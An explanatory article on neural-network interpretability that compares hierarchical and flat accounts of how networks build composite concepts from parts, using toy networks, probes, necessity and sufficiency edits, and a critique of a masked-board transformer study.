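# Hierarchical and flat representations in neural networks: how to tell whether a network builds composite concepts from their parts

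## The two hypotheses and what each predicts

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules it follows by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Much of what networks learn to recognise has parts, such as the eyes and mouth of a face or the phrases of a sentence. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find one pattern of activity that goes with a part and another that goes with the whole. It is much harder to find out whether the network computes the second pattern from the first.

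Suppose a network trained on photographs has internal patterns for wheels, windows, bodywork and cars. It might form the car pattern by combining the other three. Or it might compute the car pattern from the pixels by a separate route, perhaps using the overall outline and the grey of the road underneath, and use its wheel pattern only to tell bicycles from sledges. Both kinds of network would label ordinary photographs the same way. But if an engineer deleted the wheel pattern, the first kind would start to miss cars, while the second would label them as before.

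A wheel is a part-level concept. A car is a composite concept, which depends on which parts are present and often on how they are arranged. Under the hierarchical hypothesis, the network computes the composite concept from its own representations of the parts. Under the flat hypothesis, it computes the composite directly from the raw input, whether or not it also represents the parts. The names come from Ferry, Ching and Kawai's *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023), a study of small networks that fill in masked boards of objects.

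A flat route is direct because it bypasses the wheels, the windows and the bodywork, but it can still run through many layers and through intermediate features such as edges and textures. Whether a network is flat therefore depends on which parts the researcher chooses. A network could be flat with respect to wheels and hierarchical with respect to curved edges. There is not always one right list of parts. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a page of text, which can be divided into lines or into sentences, and neither division fits inside the other.

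*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) approaches this question through the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. In that theory, the concept "cat" has a non-arbitrary relation to "ears" and "whiskers", and a complex thought inherits its content from its constituents. A network that represents "cat" and "ears" with no causal link between them would fit the theory poorly, even if it never mislabelled a cat.

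### Two causal graphs, and a third

The hypotheses are easiest to compare as causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B.

- Hierarchical: input → parts → whole.
- Flat: input → parts, and separately input → whole.
- Mixed: input → parts → whole, together with input → whole.

In the flat graph, the input causes both the parts and the whole. They are therefore correlated across photographs even though neither affects the other, just as umbrellas and wet pavements appear together because of rain. All three graphs thus predict a correlation between the wheel pattern and the car pattern.

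In the mixed case, the representation of the composite depends partly on the representations of its parts and partly on a direct path from the input. This need not be unusual. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for the brain, in which every region of the neocortex, including the higher ones, receives its own sensory input.

### Three things called hierarchy

"Hierarchy" has at least three meanings in this literature, but the two hypotheses differ only over the relation of part to whole. For example, an ear is part of a head, and a head is part of a dog.

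Categories and subcategories form another kind of hierarchy. A dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, but a dog is not a part of a mammal. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015) objects that general descriptions of neural networks leave it unclear how the layers would encode either relation, let alone distinguish the two. *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) presents an image model that separates them. The ears, the head and the dog occupy successive levels of one column of the network, while the similarity between categories appears in how the images as a whole are arranged in its feature space. A finding that a network groups dogs with wolves, and both with other animals, is not evidence about whether it builds its representation of a dog from parts such as ears.

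The hierarchical hypothesis requires some order, because the parts have to exist before a network can combine them. But later layers don't necessarily combine what earlier layers computed, even though people often call the order of layers a hierarchy and suggest that later ones hold bigger or more abstract things. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families of language models and found that layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first. On questions that take several steps, it found no evidence that the models used their extra depth to combine intermediate results.

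### What researchers can read and change

Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs the result, called its activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In the loose sense usual in this field, a network represents a concept when some pattern of activations correlates with the concept's presence.

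In transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding (the numbers that stand for a piece of raw input, such as a word) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer deletes it. A late layer can therefore use raw input as well as earlier results, so the flat and mixed routes are possible at every depth.

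The experiments repeatedly use linear probes and erasure. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to read out a concept, without changing the network. Erasure removes from the activations the directions that a probe uses. Lovering and Pavlick find a direction that separates one concept from another, collapse it, and can then repeat the search on what remains. This removes only information that a linear classifier could use, so a later layer may still recover the concept non-linearly.

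The third tool is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input, replace some of its activations with those that a source input produced at the same place, and observe what changes downstream. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location holds the sum of the first two. If the network runs on 1, 2, 3 with the activations at that location replaced by those from a run on 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the location does not play the hypothesized role.

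### Two networks that agree on every input

Two tiny networks show why the choice of tool matters. Each takes four binary inputs, x1 to x4. One part is the pair x1 and x2, and the other is the pair x3 and x4. A pair is complete when both of its inputs are 1, and the whole, c, is present when both pairs are complete.

- Hierarchical network: a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), b = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1), c = ReLU(a + b − 1).
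- Flat network: the same a and b, but c = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3).

We can give both networks a second output, d = a + b, which counts the complete pairs. The units a and b then contribute to an output in the flat network too.

The unit a is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1. Otherwise x1 + x2 − 1 is 0 or −1, so the ReLU returns 0. The unit b works the same way for x3 and x4. In the hierarchical network, a + b − 1 is positive only when a and b are both 1, which happens only on the input 1111. In the flat network, the sum of the inputs exceeds 3 only on that same input. So in both networks c is 1 on 1111 and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. The networks also agree on d because they use the same formula for it. Since they agree on all sixteen possible inputs, no behavioural test can tell them apart.

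Probes don't distinguish the two networks either. A threshold on each unit recovers a, b and c perfectly in both. Linear rules also work on the raw input, before either network has computed anything. For example, x1 + x2 > 1.5 gives the first part, and x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 > 3.5 gives the whole. A probe for c also works on a and b alone, with the rule a + b > 1.5, even in the flat network, where c is not computed from them. This is partly because the example is a plain conjunction. If the whole were "exactly one pair complete", no linear rule on the raw input would pick it out, so a linear probe that succeeded later in the network would show that the network had computed something, but not what it had computed it from.

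If we set a to 0 while the input is 1111, c becomes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 in the hierarchical network but remains ReLU(4 − 3) = 1 in the flat one. The count d falls from 2 to 1 in both, which shows that both networks use their representation of the part. But only the effect on c is evidence about whether they use it to build the whole.

The edit works because it creates a state that never occurs on its own, in which the first pair is intact in the input but its unit has the value for an incomplete pair. An interchange intervention can create the opposite mismatch. With 0111 as the base and 1111 as the source, copying the value of a from the source to the base raises c from 0 to 1 in the hierarchical network and leaves it at 0 in the flat one.

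Such swaps are usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating causal variables in networks, defines this as the fraction of base and source pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the output of the causal model under test. When a is swapped over all 256 pairs and c is compared, the flat network matches the hierarchical graph on 232 of them, or about 91%. All of these matches are on pairs where the graph predicts no change in c. On the 24 pairs where it predicts a change, the flat network gets none right. Geiger and colleagues compute their success rates only from interventions that involve a change in the output label, and a high score without some restriction of this kind should carry little weight.

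The same paper includes an example similar to the four-input one. In one version of its adding network, a unit holds the exact sum of the first two numbers, so a probe reads it without error. But that unit's weight to the output is 0, so the partial sum is unused, and another unit produces the answer by adding all three numbers itself. The four-input case is a little harder for an experimenter because the network does use the part representation, but for a different purpose.

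Larger networks also show the gap between agreement on data and agreement under intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on coloured three-digit images in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels differ from shape-based ones. More images of the original kind would not have helped, because they never included the combinations of shape and hue that reveal the difference. New inputs can reveal it in these networks, whereas only an internal edit can distinguish the two four-input networks.

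The example network can also combine the two routes, in more than one way. With a and b as before, c = ReLU(a + b + x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 5) is correct on all sixteen inputs but needs both routes. If c is instead the larger of the hierarchical and flat formulas, either route is enough. Two edits on the input 1111 distinguish all four designs. The necessity test disrupts the part representation and keeps the raw information. The sufficiency test holds a and b at 1 and sets to 0 the raw inputs that reach c directly.

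| How c depends on parts and raw input | c after the necessity test | c after the sufficiency test |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed, both routes needed | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, either route enough | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter who ran only the necessity test would mistake the third design for the first and the fourth for the second. Khanzadeh and colleagues encountered a similar problem. Their procedure certifies that all the surviving explanations of a network agree with it under intervention, but the guarantee holds only if the true explanation was among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, certificates covering interventions on that unit could be invalid without warning, and twenty random checks refuted 69% of them. An experimenter who considers only hierarchical explanations runs the same risk.

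### What to look for in a real network

In a trained network, the outcomes are rarely exactly 0 or 1, and no one knows in advance which units represent the parts. Researchers have looked at five kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in strength.

The easiest prediction to measure is the order in which parts and wholes appear across layers. Lovering and Pavlick reason that if a network composes the whole from its parts, the parts should become readable in earlier layers than the whole. The flat hypothesis also allows this order, or any other, because a late layer can compute the whole from raw information carried forward by the residual stream. Finding the parts first therefore only weakly supports the hierarchical hypothesis. Finding the whole first would be stronger evidence against it, although the probe may be decoding the whole directly from the raw input, as it can in the four-input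 networks.

Necessity and sufficiency tests check the arrows directly, but they depend on a precise edit. Suppose an experimenter tries to erase only the first part from the flat network but also sets the raw sum x1 + x2 to its average value of 1. On the input 1111, the total drops from 4 to 3, c drops to 0, and the flat network looks hierarchical. An erasure that removes too little makes a hierarchical network look flat, because the network can still compute the whole from what remains of the part. In a sufficiency test, raw information that escapes removal can let a flat network still compute the whole, which makes it look hierarchical.

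We can also test the hypotheses without editing the network, by looking at its errors. Suppose unit a had mistakenly learned ReLU(2·x2 − 1), which ignores x1. On the input 0111, it would detect a complete pair. The hierarchical network would then detect the whole as well, but the flat network would not. Lovering and Pavlick derive two predictions of this kind for a hierarchical network. In aggregate, its accuracy on the whole should match the combined accuracies on the parts. For example, if it recognises two parts 90% and 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it should recognise the whole about 72% of the time. On a single image, if it mistakes an oval for a rectangle, it should choose the class that has the rectangle.

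The second consequence is a stricter test than the first, but neither is decisive. A flat network can miss both the wheel and the car in a blurred photograph, so the errors will coincide even though neither representation depends on the other. Lovering and Pavlick also point out the opposite problem. If a network cannot tell ovals from rectangles, the part probe and the classifier for the whole may both give random answers, and they will disagree even though they rely on the same representation.

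The two hypotheses also predict different weights. In the four-input networks the difference is directly visible, because c receives weights from a and b in one network and from x1 to x4 in the other. For transformers, Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. They developed this method on models of at most two layers that contained only attention, the operation that moves information between positions, and had much less success with the other main type of layer. A connection also shows only that an influence is possible. Even a large one makes no difference if the unit that receives it never rises above zero on real inputs.

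| Evidence | Hierarchical hypothesis | Flat hypothesis | Mixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance across layers | Parts before the whole, unless the whole is already readable from the input | No fixed order | No fixed order, though the contribution from the parts comes after them |
| Necessity: disrupt the parts, keep the raw information | The whole disappears | The whole survives | The whole weakens; it disappears if both routes are needed and survives if either is enough |
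| Sufficiency: keep the parts, remove the raw information | The whole survives | The whole disappears | The whole weakens; it disappears if both routes are needed and survives if either is enough |
| Inheritance of errors | A mistake about a part brings the matching mistake about the whole | No inheritance, though one flaw in the input can cause both mistakes | Some mistakes carry over |
| Connections in the weights | Effective paths run from the parts to the whole, with little that bypasses them | Effective paths run from the input to the whole and bypass the parts | Both kinds of path |

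## A transformer trained to fill in masked boards of objects

The necessity and sufficiency tests are hard to run on a network trained on photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the parts it might represent. Ferry and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their own objects. They placed the objects on small boards, hid some of the cells and trained transformers to fill them in. They then ran both tests by editing the transformers' internal representations.

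### The boards and the network

Each board is a grid of 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 cells. Every cell holds one token, a symbol with no meaning of its own. The vocabulary has 10 background tokens, 10 object tokens and one "unknown" token that marks hidden cells. To make a board, a program fills every cell with the same background token, then places one or more objects on top at random positions.

The part-level concepts are 10 small objects, which Ferry and colleagues call root objects. Each is a 3 by 3 grid of object tokens, drawn at random before training and then fixed. The same token can occur in several root objects, so one cell is rarely enough to identify the object it belongs to. The composite concepts are five larger objects, each made of four root objects on a 2 by 2 grid, or 36 tokens. The five composites have 20 places for root objects, so each root object fills two on average. Seeing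 one root object is therefore often not enough to identify the composite.

During training, the program randomly hides a percentage of the tokens, and the network predicts what each hidden cell contained. The network never receives labels such as "object 4" or "composite 2", so any representation of objects it forms comes from learning to predict tokens.

The network is a transformer with three blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each cell separately. The attention layer has two heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. Each cell has an embedding of 64 numbers, and each block adds its output to this embedding.

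This transformer stores each cell's position in a separate vector of 32 numbers, whereas most transformers mix the position into the cell's embedding at the start. The network attaches this vector to the embedding before each attention or feed-forward step, and no layer can change it. An experimenter can therefore edit what an embedding holds about an object without changing the position vector.

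In a search over network sizes, this configuration filled in a median of about 91% of held-out boards without a mistake, over at least three runs. It reached 100% on boards with one root object and about 91% on boards with two. Networks of the same width scored about 75% overall with one block and about 89% with two.

### How the network represents the parts

From the first attention layer onward, a linear probe could predict with nearly perfect accuracy which root object a visible token belonged to. The embeddings also changed as one would expect if the network were grouping tokens by object. Embeddings of the same token in two different objects moved apart, while embeddings of different tokens in the same object moved closer together. These changes were clearest in the attention layers.

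Ferry and colleagues also trained networks on objects with slightly different versions, in which some cells could hold either of two tokens. A probe trained on one version of each object classified the other version perfectly at the second and third attention layers. So the representation seems to stand for the object itself, not just one exact list of tokens.

They then ran an interchange intervention to test whether the network used these representations. They hid the central token of object A on one board, ran a second board with object B in the same place, exchanged some of the hidden cell's activations between the two runs, and let the network finish. If the network uses those activations to identify the object, it should now fill in the central token of B on the first board. In two examples just after the last attention layer, exchanging the 10 to 20 units that best distinguished the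 objects was enough to produce this change. With randomly chosen units, it took about 40 of the 64.

Copying activations from object B's hidden cell might also copy the identity of the missing token, which is the answer the network has to predict. A second version of the test therefore used activations averaged over many tokens of object B, and the effect was only slightly weaker.

These results concern the output, so they show that the network uses its part-level representations to fill in tokens, but not that it uses them to build composites. Similarly, the count d could not distinguish the two four-input networks.

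### Why composites appeared only with a harder task

The training boards contained composites from the start, but at first the networks did not form a linearly readable representation of them, probably because the task didn't require one. If a few tokens of a root object are hidden, the remaining tokens usually identify the object. The object and the hidden cell's place in it then determine the missing token, so knowing the composite would not help to predict it.

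Random masking almost never creates a case where it would. If each cell has an independent 25% chance of being hidden, the rate in one of the probing experiments, all nine cells of a given object are hidden about once in 262,000 boards.

Ferry and colleagues therefore trained other networks with patch masking as well, which sometimes hid an entire constituent of a composite, so the network had to infer it from the other three. They then tested both kinds of network on composites with either one token or one whole constituent hidden. The networks trained without patch masking had no linearly readable representation of the composite and didn't use the composite to fill in a missing constituent. In the networks trained with patch masking, probes could identify the composite more accurately, and the signal was clearest in the cells of a fully hidden constituent.

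Networks trained on boards without any composites still formed clear representations of the small root objects, although Ferry and colleagues mention this result without showing the data. A pattern of tokens only had to recur, and seeing part of it had to help predict the rest, for the network to represent it as an object.

A failure to find a composite representation may therefore reflect the training task more than what the architecture can learn. We can also conclude less about other networks from this experiment, because the composites appeared under a condition designed to make them useful, and we don't know how often ordinary training data makes composites useful.

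Studies of image models suggest that the choice of mask matters there too. *Evolved Hierarchical Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a model that attends mainly to similar patches nearby when some of them always remain visible. Masks that cover whole objects push the model towards wider relations. *Context Matters* (2025) similarly notes that random masking often leaves parts of an object visible, and these guide the reconstruction.

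However, hiding more is not always better. In *Context Matters*, masking whole objects became less effective when more than half of them were masked, which hid about 75% of the image. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) found that moderate masking often led models to capture high-level information, while extreme masking led them to capture more low-level information. This makes sense for the boards too, because if the program hid all four constituents, the model would have nothing to infer the composite from. But these image studies concern which information a model learns, and a model could learn to represent wholes either by building them from their parts or directly.

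### Where the network represents composites

Ferry and colleagues ran the remaining experiments on networks trained with patch masking. Each board in these experiments showed one composite with one of its four constituents hidden. They trained linear probes at four points in each block, 12 in total, and analysed visible and hidden tokens separately.

| What the probe reads | Visible tokens | Tokens of the hidden constituent |
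|---|---|---|
| Root object (level 1) | Perfectly, from the first attention layer onward | Only at a later stage |
| Composite (level 2) | Poorly at every stage | From the second attention layer onward |

They report that the pattern held across several network initialisations and sets of objects. It fits a four-step account of how the network fills in a missing constituent. First, the visible tokens come to represent their own root objects. Second, the hidden tokens combine these into a representation of the composite. Third, the network infers the missing root object from the composite and the position of the gap. Finally, it infers each missing token from that object and the cell's position within it.

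The table supports a slightly narrower account than the one in the paper's diagram. The probes found the composite representation only in hidden tokens, whereas the diagram shows visible and hidden tokens sharing it. The order in which the two representations appear is also only weak evidence for the hierarchical hypothesis.

The researchers next swapped the composite representations. Suppose composite A consists of root objects a, b, c and d, and composite B of e, f, g and h. The researchers hid object a and, in all nine of its cells, replaced the activations that carried "composite A" with average activations for composite B. If the swap worked, the network would fill in the tokens of object e.

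This worked at the second attention layer but had little or no effect at later stages, even though probes could still decode the composite there. Ferry and colleagues conclude that the network uses the composite representation only briefly. By the later stages, the network may have already turned it into a representation of the missing root object.

The swap is the strongest evidence that the composite representation affects the network's predictions, because the researchers scored it on the tokens the network predicted. But the swap changes the composite after the network has computed it, so it can't show whether that computation started from root objects or from tokens.

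### From the parts to the whole

Ferry and colleagues edited the visible tokens one stage before the composite appears. In the necessity test, they changed which root object each embedding represented while trying to preserve its token's identity.

They had developed a precise kind of edit for this purpose. It starts with a linear classifier that separates the tokens of two root objects. The classifier's weights define a direction in the 64-dimensional space of embeddings. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, z is the embedding to edit and z′ is an embedding from another object, the edit changes z to

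z + (w·z′ − w·z)w.

This exchanges the component along w and leaves the other 63 dimensions unchanged. In the earlier swaps of root objects, one such exchange was often enough to change the network's prediction. Changing the prediction by swapping individual units took 18 units on average.

The researchers first checked the edited embeddings with probes trained on unedited ones. As intended, the probes' accuracy fell for root objects but not for tokens. The researchers then continued the forward pass to the second attention layer and applied a composite probe, also trained on unedited runs. Its accuracy was low in all four networks.

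The hierarchical hypothesis predicts this result, because the token information that a flat network needs was apparently still there. An edit that removed too little information about the root objects would have had the opposite effect.

The sufficiency test did the reverse, replacing the embedding of each visible object token with the average embedding of the root object it belonged to. All nine cells of a constituent then held the same 64 numbers, which no longer showed which token was in which cell. The separate position vectors remained, so the network still had information about where each constituent was on the board. A probe for the composite still worked after this edit, again in four networks.

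A control edit used the averages of the wrong root objects, and the network no longer formed the correct composite. The edit changed the visible object tokens but not the hidden ones, which had already gathered information from the rest of the board through the first attention layer. If that information had been enough to produce the composite, the wrong averages should have made little difference.

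In the four-input example, only the purely hierarchical network lost the whole in the necessity test and kept it in the sufficiency test.

### From the whole back to the parts

The evidence is weaker for the second half of the four-step account, in which the network unpacks the composite into the missing root object. Ferry and colleagues edited the hidden tokens at the second attention layer, removing either the composite or the root object, and measured how well a probe could read the root object later in the network.

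If the network derives the root object from the composite, removing the composite should do at least as much damage as removing any information already present about the root object. It did more damage in two of the four networks and about the same in the other two. Edits along random directions did little or no harm, so editing alone doesn't explain the damage.

But the edits did not fully separate the two levels. It was easier to change the root object without affecting the composite than the other way round. Some of the damage attributed to removing the composite may therefore have come from also removing information about the root object.

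Unpacking also had no sufficiency test. To fill in a cell, the network needs to know both the composite and the cell's place within the root object, and an average embedding would remove the information about place along with the token. Earlier probe results suggested that the network stores the root object and the place fairly independently. Probes for the root object worked perfectly at places left out of their training, and probes for the place were more than 80% accurate on root objects left out of theirs. A more selective edit might therefore be possible, but none was attempted.

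### Could a flat network pass the same tests?

Ferry and colleagues describe their work on composites as a qualitative case study but later call the evidence for the hierarchical scheme "compelling". The sufficiency test is weaker than it looks, because an average embedding can still contain raw information.

Suppose one root object contains token 7 four times and another doesn't contain it at all. Since the residual stream carries each token's original embedding forward, the average for the first object will include a large contribution from token 7's embedding. The average no longer shows where the 7s were, but it still reflects how many of each token the object contains. These counts are usually enough to identify the object. If each object's nine tokens are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that any two of the 10 root objects have the same counts is only about 1 in 400.

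A flat network could use this. Imagine one that never looks at root objects and identifies a composite from the overall mix of its visible tokens. With one constituent hidden, there are 27 of these. If t₁ to t₂₇ are their raw contents, the network computes

m = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₂₇) / 27

and reads the composite from m. Replacing each token with the average of its root object doesn't change m at all, since nine copies of an average add up to the same total as the nine original tokens. This flat network would pass the sufficiency test. It would also behave as expected in the control, because the wrong root objects would give the wrong mix.

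This alternative is realistic because an attention layer can easily average information across cells. Real attention can also give some tokens more weight than others, though, and the network rescales embeddings before using them.

The case against a flat representation rests on the necessity test. If the test's edit left the token information intact, the hypothetical flat network would have kept the composite, whereas the trained networks lost it. A linear probe could still identify each token after the edit, which suggests that the information was intact. But a probe's accuracy stays the same as long as each embedding remains on the right side of the probe's boundaries, even if the edit has moved it much closer to them.

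Small shifts of this kind could have a large effect on a network that averages. When two root objects contain different tokens, the direction that best separates the objects may partly reflect those tokens. Moving an embedding along that direction might not make any single token look like another, but if the edit moves all nine of an object's tokens the same way, the shifts add up instead of cancelling out. The average could then match the wrong composite even though the token probe shows no damage.

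Ferry and colleagues also do not appear to have compared this edit with one along a random direction, although they made that comparison when they studied unpacking. It would show how easily any small disturbance destroys the composite.

Both tests also have the weakness of measuring their result with a probe. The composite probe was trained on unedited embeddings, so it may fail on edited ones because the composite has changed form, even if later layers can still use it. In the sufficiency test, the probe may succeed by reading information that the network does not use. A simple remedy would be to run the remaining layers and check whether the network still fills in the hidden constituent. The swaps of composite representations show that this kind of scoring is possible.

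A later experiment shows how much the choice can matter. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For example, the digit at position 0 of 255 in base 16 is 15. The obvious method begins by dividing N by B to the power D. A linear probe could read this quotient from the activations at the token for D with an R² of 0.96 (1 is perfect). That result alone would suggest that the network was using the obvious method.

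Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with what they would have read on a different input. If the output positions were reading the quotient, changing N or B should have changed the answer. The answer never changed when the inputs differed only in N or only in B. When the inputs differed only in D, the network switched to the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions took only the digit position from the token, even though the token held the quotient.

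This was an arithmetic task without composite objects, and the result concerns only one route through the network, so it doesn't imply that the masked-board networks work the same way.

Darade and Thorat could also read some of the intermediate quantities from networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training. Ferry and colleagues report no random-weight baseline, but their networks trained without patch masking partly make up for its absence. Those networks had the same architecture, and their composites weren't readable. The composite probes are therefore unlikely to have succeeded just because any network with this architecture mixes information from different cells. This comparison doesn't show whether training produced a hierarchical or a flat route.

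On balance, the experiment favours the hierarchical hypothesis for these small networks. In every run, the necessity test produced a result that a flat network should not show. The alternative explanation requires the edit to have caused damage that the token probe missed, which is possible but has not been shown. A contribution from a direct route is harder to rule out, because the tests measured whether a probe could identify the composite, not how much each route contributed.

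### A control with rearranged objects

A different set of objects could separate the hierarchical network from one that counts tokens. Two root objects, P and Q, would contain exactly the same nine tokens in different arrangements. P might have 1, 2, 3 in its top row where Q has 3, 2, 1. Two composites would then differ as follows:

- Composite A: P, r, s and t.
- Composite B: Q, r, s and u, in the same places.

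When the fourth constituent is hidden, the network has to fill in t if it sees P and u if it sees Q. Both boards show the same tokens the same number of times, so counting tokens can't distinguish them. In training, the network would learn to use the tokens' arrangement.

The sufficiency test would then replace each visible token with the average for its root object, as before. The averages for P and Q would have the same raw token content. If the network still filled in t for one and u for the other, it must have used something in those averages beyond a list of tokens. A network that depended on the raw contents of individual cells would do no better than chance.

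The necessity test would also improve, because token identity alone doesn't help a classifier separate P from Q. The direction the classifier finds is therefore less likely to carry information about tokens. Editing P's cells along that direction should make the network fill in u instead of t. The researchers could score both tests by the tokens the network predicts, without a composite probe.

The control would not rule out every flat route. The first attention layer might detect pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as a 1 to the left of a 2, and averages for P and Q could preserve the difference between their pairs. A network could then build composites from these pairs, without using the root objects, and still pass the control. An experimenter could make this less likely by choosing arrangements that share as many neighbouring pairs as possible.

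### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the masked-board experiment or a follow-up that repeats its tests on composites. Ferry and colleagues posted the preprint in December 2023 and have not revised it since. They do not appear to have published a peer-reviewed version or released their code. The results of each main test therefore come from four runs, all by one group using one small architecture.

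The closest later dataset is *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025), created to test how well networks infer wholes from parts. Its images contain lines that form characters and characters that form words, and the program that draws the images records every part. In one task, a network receives the lines of one to three characters in random order and must identify and locate each character.

On this task, a transformer for unordered sets with at least two self-attention layers had less than a tenth of the error of any other type of model Levi and van der Wilk tried. With only one layer, it lost this advantage, and doubling its width made little difference. They take this as a sign that the second attention layer does something useful that extra parameters can't replace.

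In the masked-board networks, by contrast, a single attention layer seems to be enough to build a composite from root objects. This may be because their task was easier. Each board contained one of only five composites, whereas the characters could appear together, so the network had to work out which lines belonged to which character.

Levi and van der Wilk gave their network the parts as input, so it could not compute the wholes directly from pixels. Their result shows that a transformer can learn to compute wholes from parts. Testing whether it does so when it could also use the raw image would require training one on the images and editing its representations of the lines.

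## Reading concepts from activations with probes and dictionaries

Editing activations takes work and requires knowing what to edit, so most claims about the concepts inside networks are based on unedited activations. Either the researcher names a concept in advance and trains a probe to find it, or an algorithm proposes a list of candidate concepts (a dictionary) and the researcher works out what each entry stands for. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the activations at one layer vary with the concept in a way a linear rule can detect. This is useful because a network has to represent wheels before it can use that representation to build one of cars. But the probe doesn't show how the pattern arose or whether any later layer uses it.

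### Why parts usually appear first

We should expect parts to become readable at earlier layers than wholes whether a network is hierarchical or flat. Wholes usually cover more of the input than their parts do and depend on it in a more complicated way, so they tend to take more layers to compute.

The layer at which a probe first succeeds also depends on factors besides how far the network has got in building the concept, such as whether the probe can predict the label from other concepts.

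### A probe that names wholes by reading parts

A probe's accuracy can suggest a partly formed composite concept when the network represents only the parts. Suppose there are five equally frequent composites, each made of four parts drawn from a set of ten, and each part is in exactly two composites. A probe that reads one of the parts on a board narrows the five composites to two, so it names the right one 50% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

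The problem gets worse when the probe reads more parts. Five composites form ten pairs, so we can assign each of ten parts to a different pair, which gives each composite four parts. Any two of a composite's parts then identify it. A linear probe can count how many of each composite's parts are present. The right composite scores 4 and every other one scores 1, so the probe is always right. The composite probes in the masked-board experiment may succeed in the same way, since a hidden cell might hold only a sum of the root objects around it.

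One remedy is to share each part among more composites. If a part occurs in r equally frequent composites, a probe that reads only that part is right 1/r of the time. If all 210 possible sets of four parts are composites, each part belongs to 84 of them, and the probe's accuracy falls to about 1.2%. A probe that reads all the parts and counts how many belong to each composite still identifies the right one, because the right set scores 4 and the next best scores 3.

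Testing a probe on held-out combinations of parts can show whether it is only counting parts. If we arrange the original five composites in a circle, five of the parts are shared by neighbours and the other five by composites two steps apart, so every composite has two parts of each kind. We can then train the probe on boards that show only the parts shared by neighbours, and test it on boards that show only the others. A probe that counts parts has learned nothing about the ones in the test, so it should do no better than chance on average. A probe that found a composite representation should still work, provided the network can infer a composite from two of its parts. Passing the test shows that the network has a composite concept, but not whether it builds that concept from its parts, because a flat network would pass as easily as a hierarchical one.

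The third remedy is to use wholes that differ only in arrangement. Four different parts fit on a 2 by 2 grid in 24 ways, so a probe that detects only which parts are present can pick the right arrangement only by chance, 1 time in 24. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explain the underlying limitation with an example in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for a duck to a vector for a capybara, the sum is the same whichever animal is on top.

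But networks may have ways to keep the arrangement. One that Wattenberg and Viégas describe is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its place before adding:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the item in one place, y is the item in the other, and A and B are fixed matrices. Swapping x and y now changes r, and a linear probe can read out each item together with its place. On the 2 by 2 grid, such a probe could again count, this time counting the parts that are in the right place. The right arrangement would score 4, and any other arrangement of the same parts would score at most 2. A probe that detects the arrangement therefore can't be reading an unordered collection of parts, but it could be reading parts labelled by place.

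The task is even harder when the whole depends on whether its parts match. Suppose the left and right positions each hold a circle or a square, all four combinations are equally common, and the whole is "both the same". If the activations record only the left shape and the right shape separately, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75%. Higher accuracy requires a non-linear step in the network. The XOR experiments below suggest that networks take such steps even when the result has no obvious use.

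### When the network has wholes but no parts

A linear probe can also detect a concept for which the network arguably has no feature. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, compares several ways neurons could represent coloured shapes. In a local code, each pairing of a colour and a shape has its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. A linear probe can detect "red" perfectly in this code by adding up all the red neurons, but Olah argues that we shouldn't say the code has a "red" feature.

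In a compositional code, separate neurons represent colours and shapes, so a red circle activates one colour neuron and one shape neuron. This takes fewer neurons than a local code, which has one neuron for each coloured shape, and a new pairing needs no new neuron. However, a local code lets a later neuron select black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, which no linear rule on the compositional code can do. A dense code gives each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over only four neurons, and a linear probe can't recover most colours and shapes from it.

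Probes for parts can thus succeed on a network that represents only wholes, and vice versa. Even if both kinds of probe succeed at the same layer, that doesn't show that the network has both kinds of concept or that it computes one from the other.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

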